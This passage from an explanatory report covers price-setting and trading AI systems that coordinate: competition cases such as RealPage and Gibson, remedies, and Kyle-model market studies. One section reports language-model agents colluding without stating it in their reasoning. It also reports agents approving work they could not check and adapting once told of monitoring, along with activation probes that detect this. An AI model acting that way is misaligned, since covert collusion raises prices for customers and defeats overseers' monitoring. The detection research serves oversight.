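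The comparison gives a better reason to be cautious about judging by conversation alone. Across the 19 models, the conversation ratings and the pair's advantage were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. Writing style may have affected the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rating was the same with or without the instruction, wrote tersely, while models with higher ratings, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote more and were more willing to coordinate.

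An agent may also plan to collude and fail, because its partner doesn't follow the plan or because neither can take the necessary action. A message proposing a high price is therefore evidence of an attempt, but an investigator needs to check the actual prices to know whether the attempt worked.

This method would be harder to apply to rival firms, because an investigator may not know the firms' profits or which sellers to suspect. Nakamura and colleagues knew what the team should maximise and which two agents to examine.

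### Signs inside the models

Agrawal and colleagues could find attempts to coordinate in the sellers' reasoning because the sellers had written them down. Reading stated reasoning misses collusion when agents act together without explaining why, or when they give a harmless reason. Rose and colleagues examined 480 rounds in which two agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from seeing enough of it to do so. In 229 rounds, at least one agent behaved in a way the researchers counted as collusion, such as approving work it couldn't verify, but the agents put the collusion into words in only two of those 229 rounds.

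That figure probably overstates how much someone reading the agents' reasoning would miss. Rose and colleagues accept that the agents may just have shown poor judgement, in which case they had no plan to write down.

They instead tried to detect collusion from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The training data came from their benchmark, NARCBench, in which four agents discuss a decision and vote on it. In half the runs, some agents had instructions to steer the vote secretly.

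The probe gives each agent a score, and a second calculation combines the group's scores. One version subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7. A large gap suggests that two agents are behaving differently from the rest.

Rose and colleagues report accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 1.00 on the committee task for all four models they tested. They then applied the probes, without further training, to a card game in which two agents exchanged hidden signals through ordinary table talk. With the best method of combining the activations, the probes scored at least 0.99 on every model. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, identified 11 of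 the 20 collusive runs.

Results were weaker in six other settings, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best method had a power of only 38%. In the earlier example of 1,000 markets, 20 of them coordinated, it would flag about eight coordinated markets and ten independent ones. For the card game, Rose and colleagues report a power of 100% at the same false-positive rate, but there were only 20 honest runs, so even with no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14%.

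No single way of combining the scores was best across models and tasks. An investigator would have to choose one in advance and might not choose the best one.

The probes transferred poorly to the agents that checked each other's work, which had not been told to collude. The best method reached 0.73, and three of the five were no better than chance. The probes may have learned to recognise agents following secret instructions, which agents that drift into collusion don't have. Many of these rounds may also have contained no collusion to detect.

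Agents may also behave differently if they know someone is monitoring them. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Das and colleagues, in which probes trained on NARCBench still mostly ranked colluding agents above honest ones after the colluders learned of the monitoring. But a threshold set beforehand could miss many more colluders.

Activations are also harder to obtain than messages. All four models that Rose and colleagues tested have public parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them and record their activations. If a seller rents access to a closed model, the seller's logs won't contain the activations, so the investigator will need the developer's help.

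## From a suspicious pattern to a competition case and a remedy

None of the five checks proves that anyone broke competition law. Under US and EU law, the offence is an agreement, or something close to one, and a high price is at most evidence of it. After a screen flags a market, the authority therefore has to find out what the people behind the systems knew and arranged.

### What an authority has to prove

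Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, describes three kinds of agreement:

- A horizontal agreement is one between competitors. If they agree to fix prices, the agreement is unlawful per se, and nobody has to prove that it did harm.
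- A vertical agreement is one between firms at different stages of supply, such as a software company and its client. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, which asks whether it substantially harmed competition.
- A hub-and-spoke conspiracy combines the two. The supplier is the hub, its contracts are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors forms the rim.

Without a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors, only a set of separate vertical contracts remains. The Ninth Circuit accepts that this agreement can be tacit, so the competitors don't have to write it down or say it aloud. But a tacit agreement is still an understanding between people, whereas what economists call tacit collusion can arise between two programs whose owners know nothing about each other.

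Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, the European Court of Justice requires each firm to decide its own conduct and rules out even indirect contact that influences a competitor. The leading case on software is *Eturas* (2016), in which a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts and built the cap into its system. Agencies that knew of the cap and went along with it could be held liable, unless they had objected publicly or consistently departed from it.

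Parallel pricing alone meets neither test. A filling station can see its rival's sign across the road, and banning it from responding would also stop it from matching price cuts. Linked residuals can justify opening an investigation, but the authority then needs evidence of contact, shared confidential data or a common plan.

### Software that carries out a human agreement

In the simplest cases, people make an agreement and use software to carry it out. In August 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site. Each set its repricing software to undercut every rival except the other. When the software failed, their employees complained by email. One wrote, "Presume your software is broken, so had to remove you from ignore list."

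The emails made the case easy to prove, but the software settings were also evidence, since a seller acting alone has little reason to exempt one named rival. Public prices could have provided similar evidence. A test like Bajari and Ye's exchangeability test could use them to check whether a seller treats one competitor differently from the rest.

In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, argued that automation leaves investigators more evidence than older cartels did. Automated bids, changes of settings and queries to a language model all leave records, and engineers and account managers may know about an arrangement that only a few executives would have known about in the past. In January 2026 the department announced its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million for information that led to bid-rigging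 charges in online used-car auctions. Such rewards will help much less when programs have learned to coordinate by themselves, because there may be nobody who knows about the coordination and can report it.

### A supplier that pools its clients' data

The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose rent-setting software appeared in the first check, in August 2024, and added six landlords in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises three allegations:

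- Landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors.
- They agreed to use software designed to align their pricing. Its "guardrails" overrode the model's normal results in ways that tended to push rents up.
- RealPage used its store of data to monopolise the market for such software.

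A lawyer for RealPage told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors said that one landlord had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Without a comparison with nearby buildings, that figure is weak evidence of the software's effect.

The settlement mainly restricts the data RealPage can use. When its software recommends a rent, it may use public data and the landlord's own confidential data, but not competitors' confidential data, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. Existing models may not use location at any level narrower than a state. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance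 for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

In the earlier example, the software could no longer use the landlord's ten empty flats to set competitors' rents the same day. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project objected, in comments reported by Common Dreams, that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. He has a point about the mechanism, since clients of one supplier still share a pricing rule and the settlement's main terms don't specify whose profit the software may maximise.

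A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing under the deal, according to Newsday. Several states are still pursuing their own claims. They disagree with RealPage about whether the federal deal has made those claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

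In October 2026, a court in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in separate class settlements with renters (Monterose 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). That is less than a third of the roughly $1.26 billion a year in extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate for 2019 implies. The settlements don't decide whether using the software was unlawful.

### The same software, bought independently

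*Gibson* concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used price-recommendation software from one company, Cendyn. The hotels adopted it at different times over about a decade, starting in 2004. The plaintiffs first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, but dropped that claim on appeal. They didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Their remaining argument was that several competitors had bought the same software and prices had then risen. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough, because nothing in the licences limited the hotels' ability or incentive to compete.

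Eleven months later, in July 2026, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, allowed a claim about the same software to proceed in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. Guests at Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that the software combined the hotels' current, confidential data, and that each hotel knew its competitors were supplying theirs. They also alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations, that the supplier scored hotels on how often they overrode them, and that room rates rose while occupancy fell. The court made no finding about how the software works. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes in the two cases to the facts alleged, not to a disagreement about the law.

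The *Gibson* plaintiffs had also alleged 90% acceptance, so high acceptance didn't distinguish the two cases. The important questions were whether the software pooled confidential data and whether the hotels knew. An investigator with access to the software could test for pooling by changing one hotel's confidential occupancy figure and seeing whether the price recommended to another hotel changes. If it doesn't, the data could still have influenced the model during training, so the investigator would also have to check the training records. Finding out whether the hotels knew requires contracts, sales material and witnesses.

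The *Gibson* plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review their case. They argue that default settings and automation can influence prices even when a hotel is free to ignore the recommended price (Brenner, 2026, *From The Strip To SCOTUS*).

The Justice Department takes a similar view of optional recommendations. In a 2023 court filing quoted in *Collusion By Code* (O'Brien, 2026), it argued that competitors can commit per se price fixing by knowingly combining confidential data in an algorithm they rely on, even if the algorithm only recommends prices. Glad applied the same reasoning to language models. He noted that many AI providers train on what users enter, so a model could become the hub if competitors give it confidential data and know that their rivals are doing the same. He added that he wasn't previewing a charging theory. On this reasoning, two firms that only license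 the same base model, without pooling data, would have no rim, the agreement that links competitors to each other.

Two states have passed laws on pricing software that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It defines a common pricing algorithm as one that uses competitors' data, whether confidential or public, so it partly answers Hepner's objection. It also makes complaints harder to dismiss, because plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's 2025 law covers only housing, and restricts landlords' use of software that combines several owners' data to recommend rents. Because both laws concern shared software, neither would apply to two sellers whose separate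 programs had learned to keep prices high.

### Systems that learned on their own

Article 101 doesn't cover such programs if no human agreed to anything or knew of the coordination, according to the briefing on *Eturas*. UK law has the same gap because its ban on anti-competitive agreements requires a meeting of human minds, according to a second law-firm briefing on Mondaq, about the CMA's position in 2026. The CMA nevertheless lists autonomous coordination among the risks of AI pricing, along with algorithms that respond so predictably that rivals can anticipate them. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors address algorithmic pricing, and a Commission official said in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involved such pricing.

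In a market investigation, the UK's CMA can also impose remedies, including the sale of part of a business, without showing that firms had an agreement or did anything wrong. Its investigation of hotel chains, opened in February 2026, is a more traditional case about suspected sharing of sensitive information through a data provider.

For the US, Glad argues that intent depends on what people knew and did, no matter who or what wrote the pricing rule. That covers a manager who knowingly uses an agent to coordinate with a competitor, but not Harrington's two booksellers, who each bought a program without knowing about the other's.

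### Should learned coordination be unlawful?

Customers pay the same high price whether managers or programs arrived at it. If liability depends on what people knew, firms also have a reason not to examine their software too closely. According to Harrington, courts rely on messages because nobody could observe a manager's reasons, but this difficulty applies less to programs that an investigator can test.

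The main objection is that a firm may have no practical way to comply. Even a harmless prompt can lead to high prices, and the result may depend on a rival's system that the firm has never seen. Punishing the pattern itself could also mean punishing mostly firms that had adapted lawfully, since 49 of the 65 flags in the earlier screening example were false. Idowu and colleagues add that collusive outcomes are very hard to trace to a particular agent or stage of its training, and that severe sanctions could discourage legitimate cooperation.

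Hartline and colleagues' swap-regret audit would at least give each firm a standard it could meet alone, but honest sellers could rarely produce a long enough record. For now, the case for fining firms over learned coordination is weak. It is much easier to justify letting authorities correct it without blaming anyone, as the CMA can, because a mistaken finding then does less damage. Legislators could also make a firm liable if it kept using a program after an authority had shown it that the program was sustaining high prices. The firm would then be responsible for a decision a person knowingly made.

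### What the evidence says about remedies

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, published in September 2026, tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market. The agents received one of two prompts from Fish and colleagues, P1 (avoid undermining profit) or P2 (consider undercutting). The study ran each combination seven times and measured prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

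- The warning told agents in their prompt that someone was monitoring the market.
- The damages remedy reduced an agent's profit according to how far it had overcharged so far and how likely the authority was to notice. If an agent earned 30, had accumulated overcharges of 70 and faced a 2% chance of detection, it would see a profit of 28.6. Agents saw only the reduced profit and not the formula.
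- The new entrant was a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers.

| Remedy | Average price, P1 | Collusion index, P1 | P1 runs above competitive price | Collusion index, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | −0.04 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | −0.09 |
| New entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | −0.57 |

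The last row uses a competitive price of 1.38, because a third seller changes the benchmark.

With so few runs, the drop from seven runs to six under the warning could easily be chance, but the drop to none with a new entrant almost certainly isn't. The entrant's effect is still hard to interpret, because a third seller takes customers from the other two even if they were never coordinating. The damages remedy doesn't change the number of sellers, but the authority has to know the competitive and monopoly prices to apply it. If it overestimates costs, it will also overestimate the competitive price and miss some of the overcharge.

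Replacing prompt P1 with P2, with no other remedy, lowered the index by 0.74, more than the warning (0.33) or the damages (0.49). But P2 took prices below the competitive level, which few firms would accept. GPT-4 agents given the same prompt had stayed above that level, so an authority couldn't approve one wording and expect it to work with every model.

Penalties can also act directly on a program's learning. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning programs received a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. However, two sellers charging the same high price would avoid the penalty because both would be at the average.

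The best experimental evidence for limiting data is Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' finding that hiding the rival's price roughly halved the collusion index. But hiding posted prices would also make it harder for customers to compare offers, so restrictions make more sense for confidential data and future plans. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping, where the European Commission got companies to stop announcing price rises they weren't committed to. The evidence for requiring a variety of algorithms is weaker. In Lee's experiment, mixing two vendors' models didn't reliably lower profits, although markets with all four models came close to the competitive level.

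Online marketplaces can also rank cheaper sellers higher. In the earlier example, two sellers each earned 10 at the high price, 15 from undercutting and 6 under competition, so they needed a discount factor of at least 0.56 to keep prices high. If better placement raised the profit from undercutting to 20, they would need at least 0.71 (10/14). Experimenters commonly use 0.95, so a change this size might not be enough to bring prices down. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), cited in the mitigation study, simulated ranking rules with Q-learning sellers and found that the rules can help customers but may need to take sellers' past prices into account.

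Investigators need records of who deployed which agent to repeat a forced price change or a rewording test on a language model, though the records alone wouldn't lower prices. The records should be attached to the firm as well as the model. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could replace a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1% of its parameters. Nobody has settled when a modified agent counts as a new one.

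## Trading systems in financial markets

Sellers' systems can collude by charging more, while trading systems, which usually don't set prices, can collude by buying or selling less. A trading system's orders move the market price against it. Suppose two funds' systems both work out that a share trading at 100 is really worth 110. Whatever either fund buys raises the price for both, so each would profit if the other bought less. If both hold back, they pay less per share, but the price stays further from 110. Collusion between informed traders therefore makes prices less informative. It can also worsen liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade without moving the price.

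### What informed traders gain by holding back

Economists usually analyse this with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. In its simplest version, three groups trade in a single round:

- Informed traders know the asset's true value.
- Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it can't tell who is informed. It sets the price at its best estimate of the value and takes the other side of the trades.

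Let v be the gap between the asset's true value and its expected value. The market maker moves the price away from the expected value by λ for every unit of total orders. If n informed traders compete, the model works out as follows:

1. A trader that orders x earns x × (v − the price move). If each of the other traders orders βv, its best order is v × (1 − λ(n − 1)β) ÷ 2λ.
2. All the traders face the same problem, so β = 1 ÷ (λ(n + 1)), and together they order nv ÷ (λ(n + 1)).
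3. Their orders move the price by nv ÷ (n + 1) on average, so it covers n/(n + 1) of the distance to the true value.
4. The market maker's estimates are right on average only if λ = √n ÷ (n + 1) × σv ÷ σu, where σv and σu are the standard deviations of the value and of the noise orders.
5. The traders' joint profit is then √n ÷ (n + 1) × σv × σu.

Traders acting as one behave like a single informed trader, so n is 1 however many of them there are. With both standard deviations set to 1, the results are:

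| | Acting as one | Two competing | Five competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of information revealed | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Joint profit | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Price move per unit ordered (λ) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The share revealed is also the fraction by which the orders reduce the market maker's initial uncertainty, measured as variance. In the example of the share worth 110, the price would average 106.67 with two competing traders and 105 if they acted as one. Two traders gain only 6% by acting as one, but five gain 34%. Noise traders pay for the entire gain, because each unit they trade then moves the price further against them.

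Each trader also has a reason to cheat. When two traders act as one, each orders 0.5v. If one secretly orders 0.75v, its profit rises by 12.5% and its partner's falls by 25%. The partner can work out the total orders from the price, but not how much of the total was noise. When v is 1, cheating adds 0.25 to the total, while noise typically adds or subtracts about 1. Less noise doesn't make cheating easier to spot, because informed traders have to shrink their orders in proportion to the noise that hides them.

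### Programs that learn to trade on information

In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether learning programs would trade less aggressively without anyone telling them to. Two Q-learning programs traded in an extended version of Kyle's market model. In each period they traded a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value became known at the end of the period.

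The main addition was a group of contrarian investors, who bought when the price was below its long-run average and sold when it was above, whatever the news. The market maker also wanted to avoid holding a large position. When there were many contrarians, the market maker mostly set the price at which they would absorb the other orders. An order's effect on the price then hardly depended on the amount of noise, so informed traders no longer had to place smaller orders when there was little noise.

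Each program's inputs were the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. It chose among 15 order sizes and had a discount factor of 0.95. Dou and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times, ending each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Runs lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during US market hours, even 20 million periods would take more than three years, so a firm would have to train such a program in a simulated market.

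Besides the profit index, Dou and colleagues measured how much of the order flow came from informed traders, how strongly noise orders disturbed the market maker's position, and how far prices were from true values.

The average index was above 0 at every noise level tested, and it was highest when noise was very low or very high. With many contrarians and little noise, the index was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. A perfect cartel in this market would earn 12.5% above that level. When the index was higher, prices were less informative, liquidity was worse and pricing errors were larger.

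### Threats in quiet markets

When noise is low, the last price shows fairly clearly how aggressively everyone traded. The programs can therefore use what economists call a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade less aggressively as long as the price moves moderately, and more aggressively after it moves too far.

To test for this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that pushed the price against the programs. An order of about 0.25% of a program's usual order size had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led the programs to trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the one after. When Dou and colleagues instead forced one program to trade more for one period, both programs traded aggressively in the next period and both lost profit. When the programs could no longer see the last price, the index fell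 to zero.

Together these tests are good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept profits high. Dou and colleagues also found that no small change of strategy would have been profitable, but longer plans might still have been, as they were against Q-learning sellers in the fourth check.

### Shared caution in noisy markets

When noise was high, neither program responded to a noise order or to its partner's forced deviation. Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits to a bias in learning.

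Suppose a bold order earns 12 on average, but noise makes the result either 112 or −88. A cautious order earns about 10. The program starts with correct estimates of both and gives each new result a weight of 10%. After a loss of 88, its estimate for the bold order drops to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 88, or 2, so it switches to the cautious order and rarely tries the bold one again. After a gain of 112, the estimate rises to 22, but it drifts back towards 12 as the program keeps placing bold orders. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Because noise affects large orders most, both programs end up trading cautiously, which raises their joint profit.

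The two mechanisms respond differently to the same changes. In quiet markets, the index rose when noise fell or when the programs gave more weight to future profit. In noisy markets, it rose when noise increased, and the weight given to future profit made little difference.

A new partner would probably also affect learned threats and learned caution differently. Threats may fail between programs that trained separately, as they did between Q-learning sellers. A program's learned caution is stored in its own estimates, so it could persist whoever the program trades against. For rival funds that train their systems separately, this bias toward caution may therefore be a greater risk than learned threats, at least where markets are noisy.

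Who loses depends on the market. With many contrarians and little noise, each program earned about 54 per period, and the contrarians lost about 108. With high noise, the programs earned about as much as before, but the contrarians lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

Dou and colleagues also argue that threats can't work when there are few contrarians, however little noise the market has, because the market is then close to Kyle's original model. Their proof supports this better than their simulations do. Under their pricing formula, the market maker in those simulations gave its estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4%, so the market was still far from Kyle's model. The programs' orders were also about a hundred times smaller than in the main set-up, so the same amount of noise would have hidden them much better. That alone could explain the absence of threats.

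Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. The shared bias isn't collusion in Harrington's sense either, since the traders don't punish one another. Dou and colleagues count it as collusion because profits exceed the competitive level and a trader could gain in the short term at the others' expense by deviating.

### Cloning a market to test for punishment

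Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly for punishment in both trading and pricing. They copied a running market, including its agents, histories, notes and random draws. In the copy, they forced one agent to deviate for one period, then compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that fully matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original.

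In Kyle's market without contrarians, Q-learning traders were 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading. But the rival never reacted to a deviation, and deviating was profitable. Programs designed to maximize only current profit traded even less, although future punishment could not deter them. The effect disappeared when the programs also learned what their other orders would have earned. These results support Dou and colleagues' explanation of the learning bias. With much less noise, the rival did respond to deviations, but too weakly to make them unprofitable. That doesn't contradict Dou and colleagues' finding about threats, which depended on having many contrarians.

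Tran and Yu prompted language models to trade but didn't train them. The models earned no more than the competitive profit, so there was no cartel to enforce. Tran and Yu found no significant punishing response in any of the 24 tests where the traders could see each other's orders. Traders instructed to punish did respond, so the method could detect punishment.

Language-model traders can appear to collude even when they ignore their rivals. Tran and Yu trained small models against copies of themselves using reinforcement learning, which rewards profitable actions. One model learned to set its order size equal to the number given as the asset's value. In one market, this earned it about 15% more than it would have earned under competition, as much as a cartel would earn. But the model was not responding to its rival, and it traded the same way when it had none.

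An index of trading volume can be very misleading for such a rule. Under Tran and Yu's formula, two traders that always order the asset's value score 1.17, beyond the cartel level, when noise orders vary twice as much as the value. With identical behaviour, the traders score −1.66, far more aggressive than competition, when noise orders and the value vary equally.

### What training against different rivals teaches

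In the pricing market, Tran and Yu trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters against three kinds of rival, then paired it with a copy of itself.

| Trained against | Behaviour learned | Profit index | Response to a 10% price cut | Does a 10% cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Adds a fixed amount to cost | 0.10 | None | Not clearly |
| A seller that copies its last price | Keeps the price high | 0.96 | None | Yes |
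| A seller that often undercuts it | Copies the rival's last price | 0.96 | Matches the cut | No |

The table shows one training run for each rival. The last two pairs charged almost the same prices and earned almost the same profits, so price records wouldn't distinguish them. Only a forced price cut showed that one pair could punish undercutting.

This enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs against the undercutting seller, and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. Without help, none of the language models learned to wage the price war that would have stopped that seller from undercutting. In each of the nine runs, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely to learn that it was profitable. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned to wage the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed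 about 30 times as much experience.

An investigator who finds high prices should therefore ask what kind of rival the system trained against, as well as which model it uses. Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a language model instructed to care only about current profit. This is another reason not to interpret the pattern as punishment.

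### Agents that sell against a deadline

Trading systems also carry out large orders that someone else has decided on. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) had two agents each sell 100 shares within ten periods, starting from a price of 10. Each sale lowered the price for both agents, and part of the drop was permanent. Each agent could see past prices and its own trades, but not the other agent's trades.

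If two traders each sell ten shares per period, each loses 13 on shares initially worth 1,000. But each would like to sell before the other's sales push the price down, so when they compete, both rush to sell and lose more. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2024) found that learning agents could avoid part of this extra loss, and suggested forcing deviations to find out why.

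Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents. All ten pairs had lower costs than competition would produce, but higher costs than if both agents had sold at an even pace. To find a profitable deviation, they trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the usual selling schedule. They then forced one of the original agents to make the new agent's first trade and let it choose its later trades freely.

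The other agent sold slightly faster over the next four periods, which lowered the price while the deviating agent still held most of its shares. In all ten pairs, whichever agent deviated lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. The retaliating agent lost almost nothing compared with keeping to its usual schedule, but it could have earned more with a schedule that hurt the other agent less.

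This is the clearest evidence of effective punishment among these trading studies, but its scope is narrow. Koulouris and Campajola report the result for 10,000 test cases, but the evidence is closer to 20 distinct cases, because the market had almost no noise and the 500 repetitions for each pair and role were nearly identical. They also replaced only one trade, so a longer deviation might still have been profitable. With realistic noise, an agent might be unable to tell a rival's extra sales from ordinary trading. Koulouris and Campajola leave stronger noise, more agents and other deviations to future work.

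### Market makers

A market maker earns the spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. Collusion between market makers is closer to ordinary price fixing because a wider spread raises costs for everyone who trades with them.

Cont and Xiong (2024) modelled competing market makers with deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. Spreads settled strictly above the competitive level, according to *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024). This result doesn't show that a market maker would be worse off if it narrowed its spread, so it is not evidence of punishment.

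Dou and colleagues point out that other studies of learning market makers, by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo and by Cartea and colleagues, used programs that kept no record of past events. Like the bandit algorithms that set prices, these programs couldn't learn to punish a rival.

### No established case in a live market

As of October 2026, nobody has publicly established that separately run learning systems colluded in a live financial market. According to an earlier version of Dou and colleagues' paper, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, though this was not a finding about particular firms. Goldstein (2026) explained at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum that researchers rely on simulations partly because data for studying real markets are hard to obtain.

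Human traders have colluded, and screening price data can help expose it. In 1994, Christie and Schultz reported that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at a quarter of a dollar or more. The US Justice Department investigated and settled with 24 firms in 1996. Its evidence included recorded phone calls between traders. Investigators might find no such calls if two programs had learned to keep spreads wide.

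### Crowding

Trading systems can also act together in ways that hurt them all. Crowding occurs when similar systems buy or sell the same assets at the same time, usually because they respond to the same signal or have similar risk limits.

Under Koulouris and Campajola's price rule, a single agent selling ten shares per period would lose 6.5 in total. If a second agent starts selling at the same time because it runs on the same model, each loses 13. Neither gains from the other's presence, so this is not collusion. If both then race to sell first, they lose more.

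In August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds with similar portfolios suffered heavy losses within a few days, probably because some started selling and drove down the prices of what the others held. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research which found that high-frequency traders worsened the fall in US share prices during the Flash Crash of May 2010, as liquidity disappeared, but didn't start it.

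The same similarity between systems could support collusion. In the earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that similar algorithms help both of their collusion mechanisms but are not necessary for either. They compare a shared base model to the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, although firms that merely license the same model would have no agreement among themselves (the "rim").

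An investigator can look at three things to tell crowding from collusion between informed traders:

- Collusion raises the participants' profits above what they would earn by competing, while crowding lowers them.
- Colluding traders place smaller orders than competitors would. In a crowded market, many large orders arrive together.
- Colluding traders leave the price short of the true value, so it should keep moving in the same direction when the news becomes public. Forced selling can push it too far, in which case it should recover.

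None of these signs is conclusive alone. Informed traders leave the price somewhat short of the true value even when they compete, and a price may fail to recover after a sale because bad news arrived during it.

In its April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead to crowding, with firms taking increasingly similar positions and acting alike under stress. It also said that autonomous systems might learn that stress creates opportunities for profit and act to make stress more likely.

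### What order records make possible

Ordinary trade data contain only completed trades. Aldridge describes a study by Aquilina and colleagues that used London Stock Exchange message data, which also included failed orders. Such data can show that a firm tried to trade, or that it repeatedly withdrew its orders when a particular rival appeared.

Records of who is behind each order also help investigators detect coordination. In 2012 the SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail to link orders across US markets to the accounts that placed them. EU rules require trading firms to record which algorithm made an investment decision and which one carried it out. With such records, an investigator can group accounts by owner before testing for coordination, rather than having to infer common ownership from bids, as in the Ethereum auctions. But the records may not show that two separately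 owned algorithms run on the same base model.

The five checks transfer unevenly:

- **Comparison with a benchmark.** Once an option has expired, an investigator can compare each account's orders with what the option turned out to be worth. Prices alone are not enough. A price that reveals half the available information could come from five colluding traders or from only one informed trader. The investigator also has to estimate how much each account knew when it traded.
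- **Linked residuals.** In Kyle's model, the orders of two competing informed traders move together perfectly even after an analyst has accounted for all public information, because both know the same private fact. This check would therefore flag them as colluding. Adding the asset's later value to the analysis would help, but only as far as the traders had predicted it correctly.
- **Profit passed up.** This check can detect both of Dou and colleagues' mechanisms, since it doesn't matter why a trader held back. But the amounts may be small. At a profit index of 0.75 in their market with many contrarians, a trader could have raised its profit in a single period by only about 3%. Errors in estimating how orders move the price could easily hide that.
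- **Forced changes.** An authority can't simply make a fund place bad orders in a live market. It could test the systems in a simulated one, and EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms before using them. Tran and Yu suggest a replica of the market for agents that nobody can copy while they are running. Large trades by uninformed investors, such as an index fund's scheduled purchases, might serve as natural experiments. If several informed accounts traded more aggressively after each of these trades, that would fit a price-trigger strategy.
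- **Messages.** Traders' chats and calls matter as before, and agents may also communicate openly, like the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' double auction. Orders can carry signals too. An investigator with cancelled orders as well as completed trades could check whether one system reacts to patterns in another's orders that have no apparent trading purpose.

The natural experiments are probably the most promising of these methods for a live market, because they need no access to the systems. But the reaction is evidence of coordination only if it is stronger than competition would explain, since a large purchase also changes the prices at which every other trader can profitably buy and sell.

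### Intent and market-abuse rules

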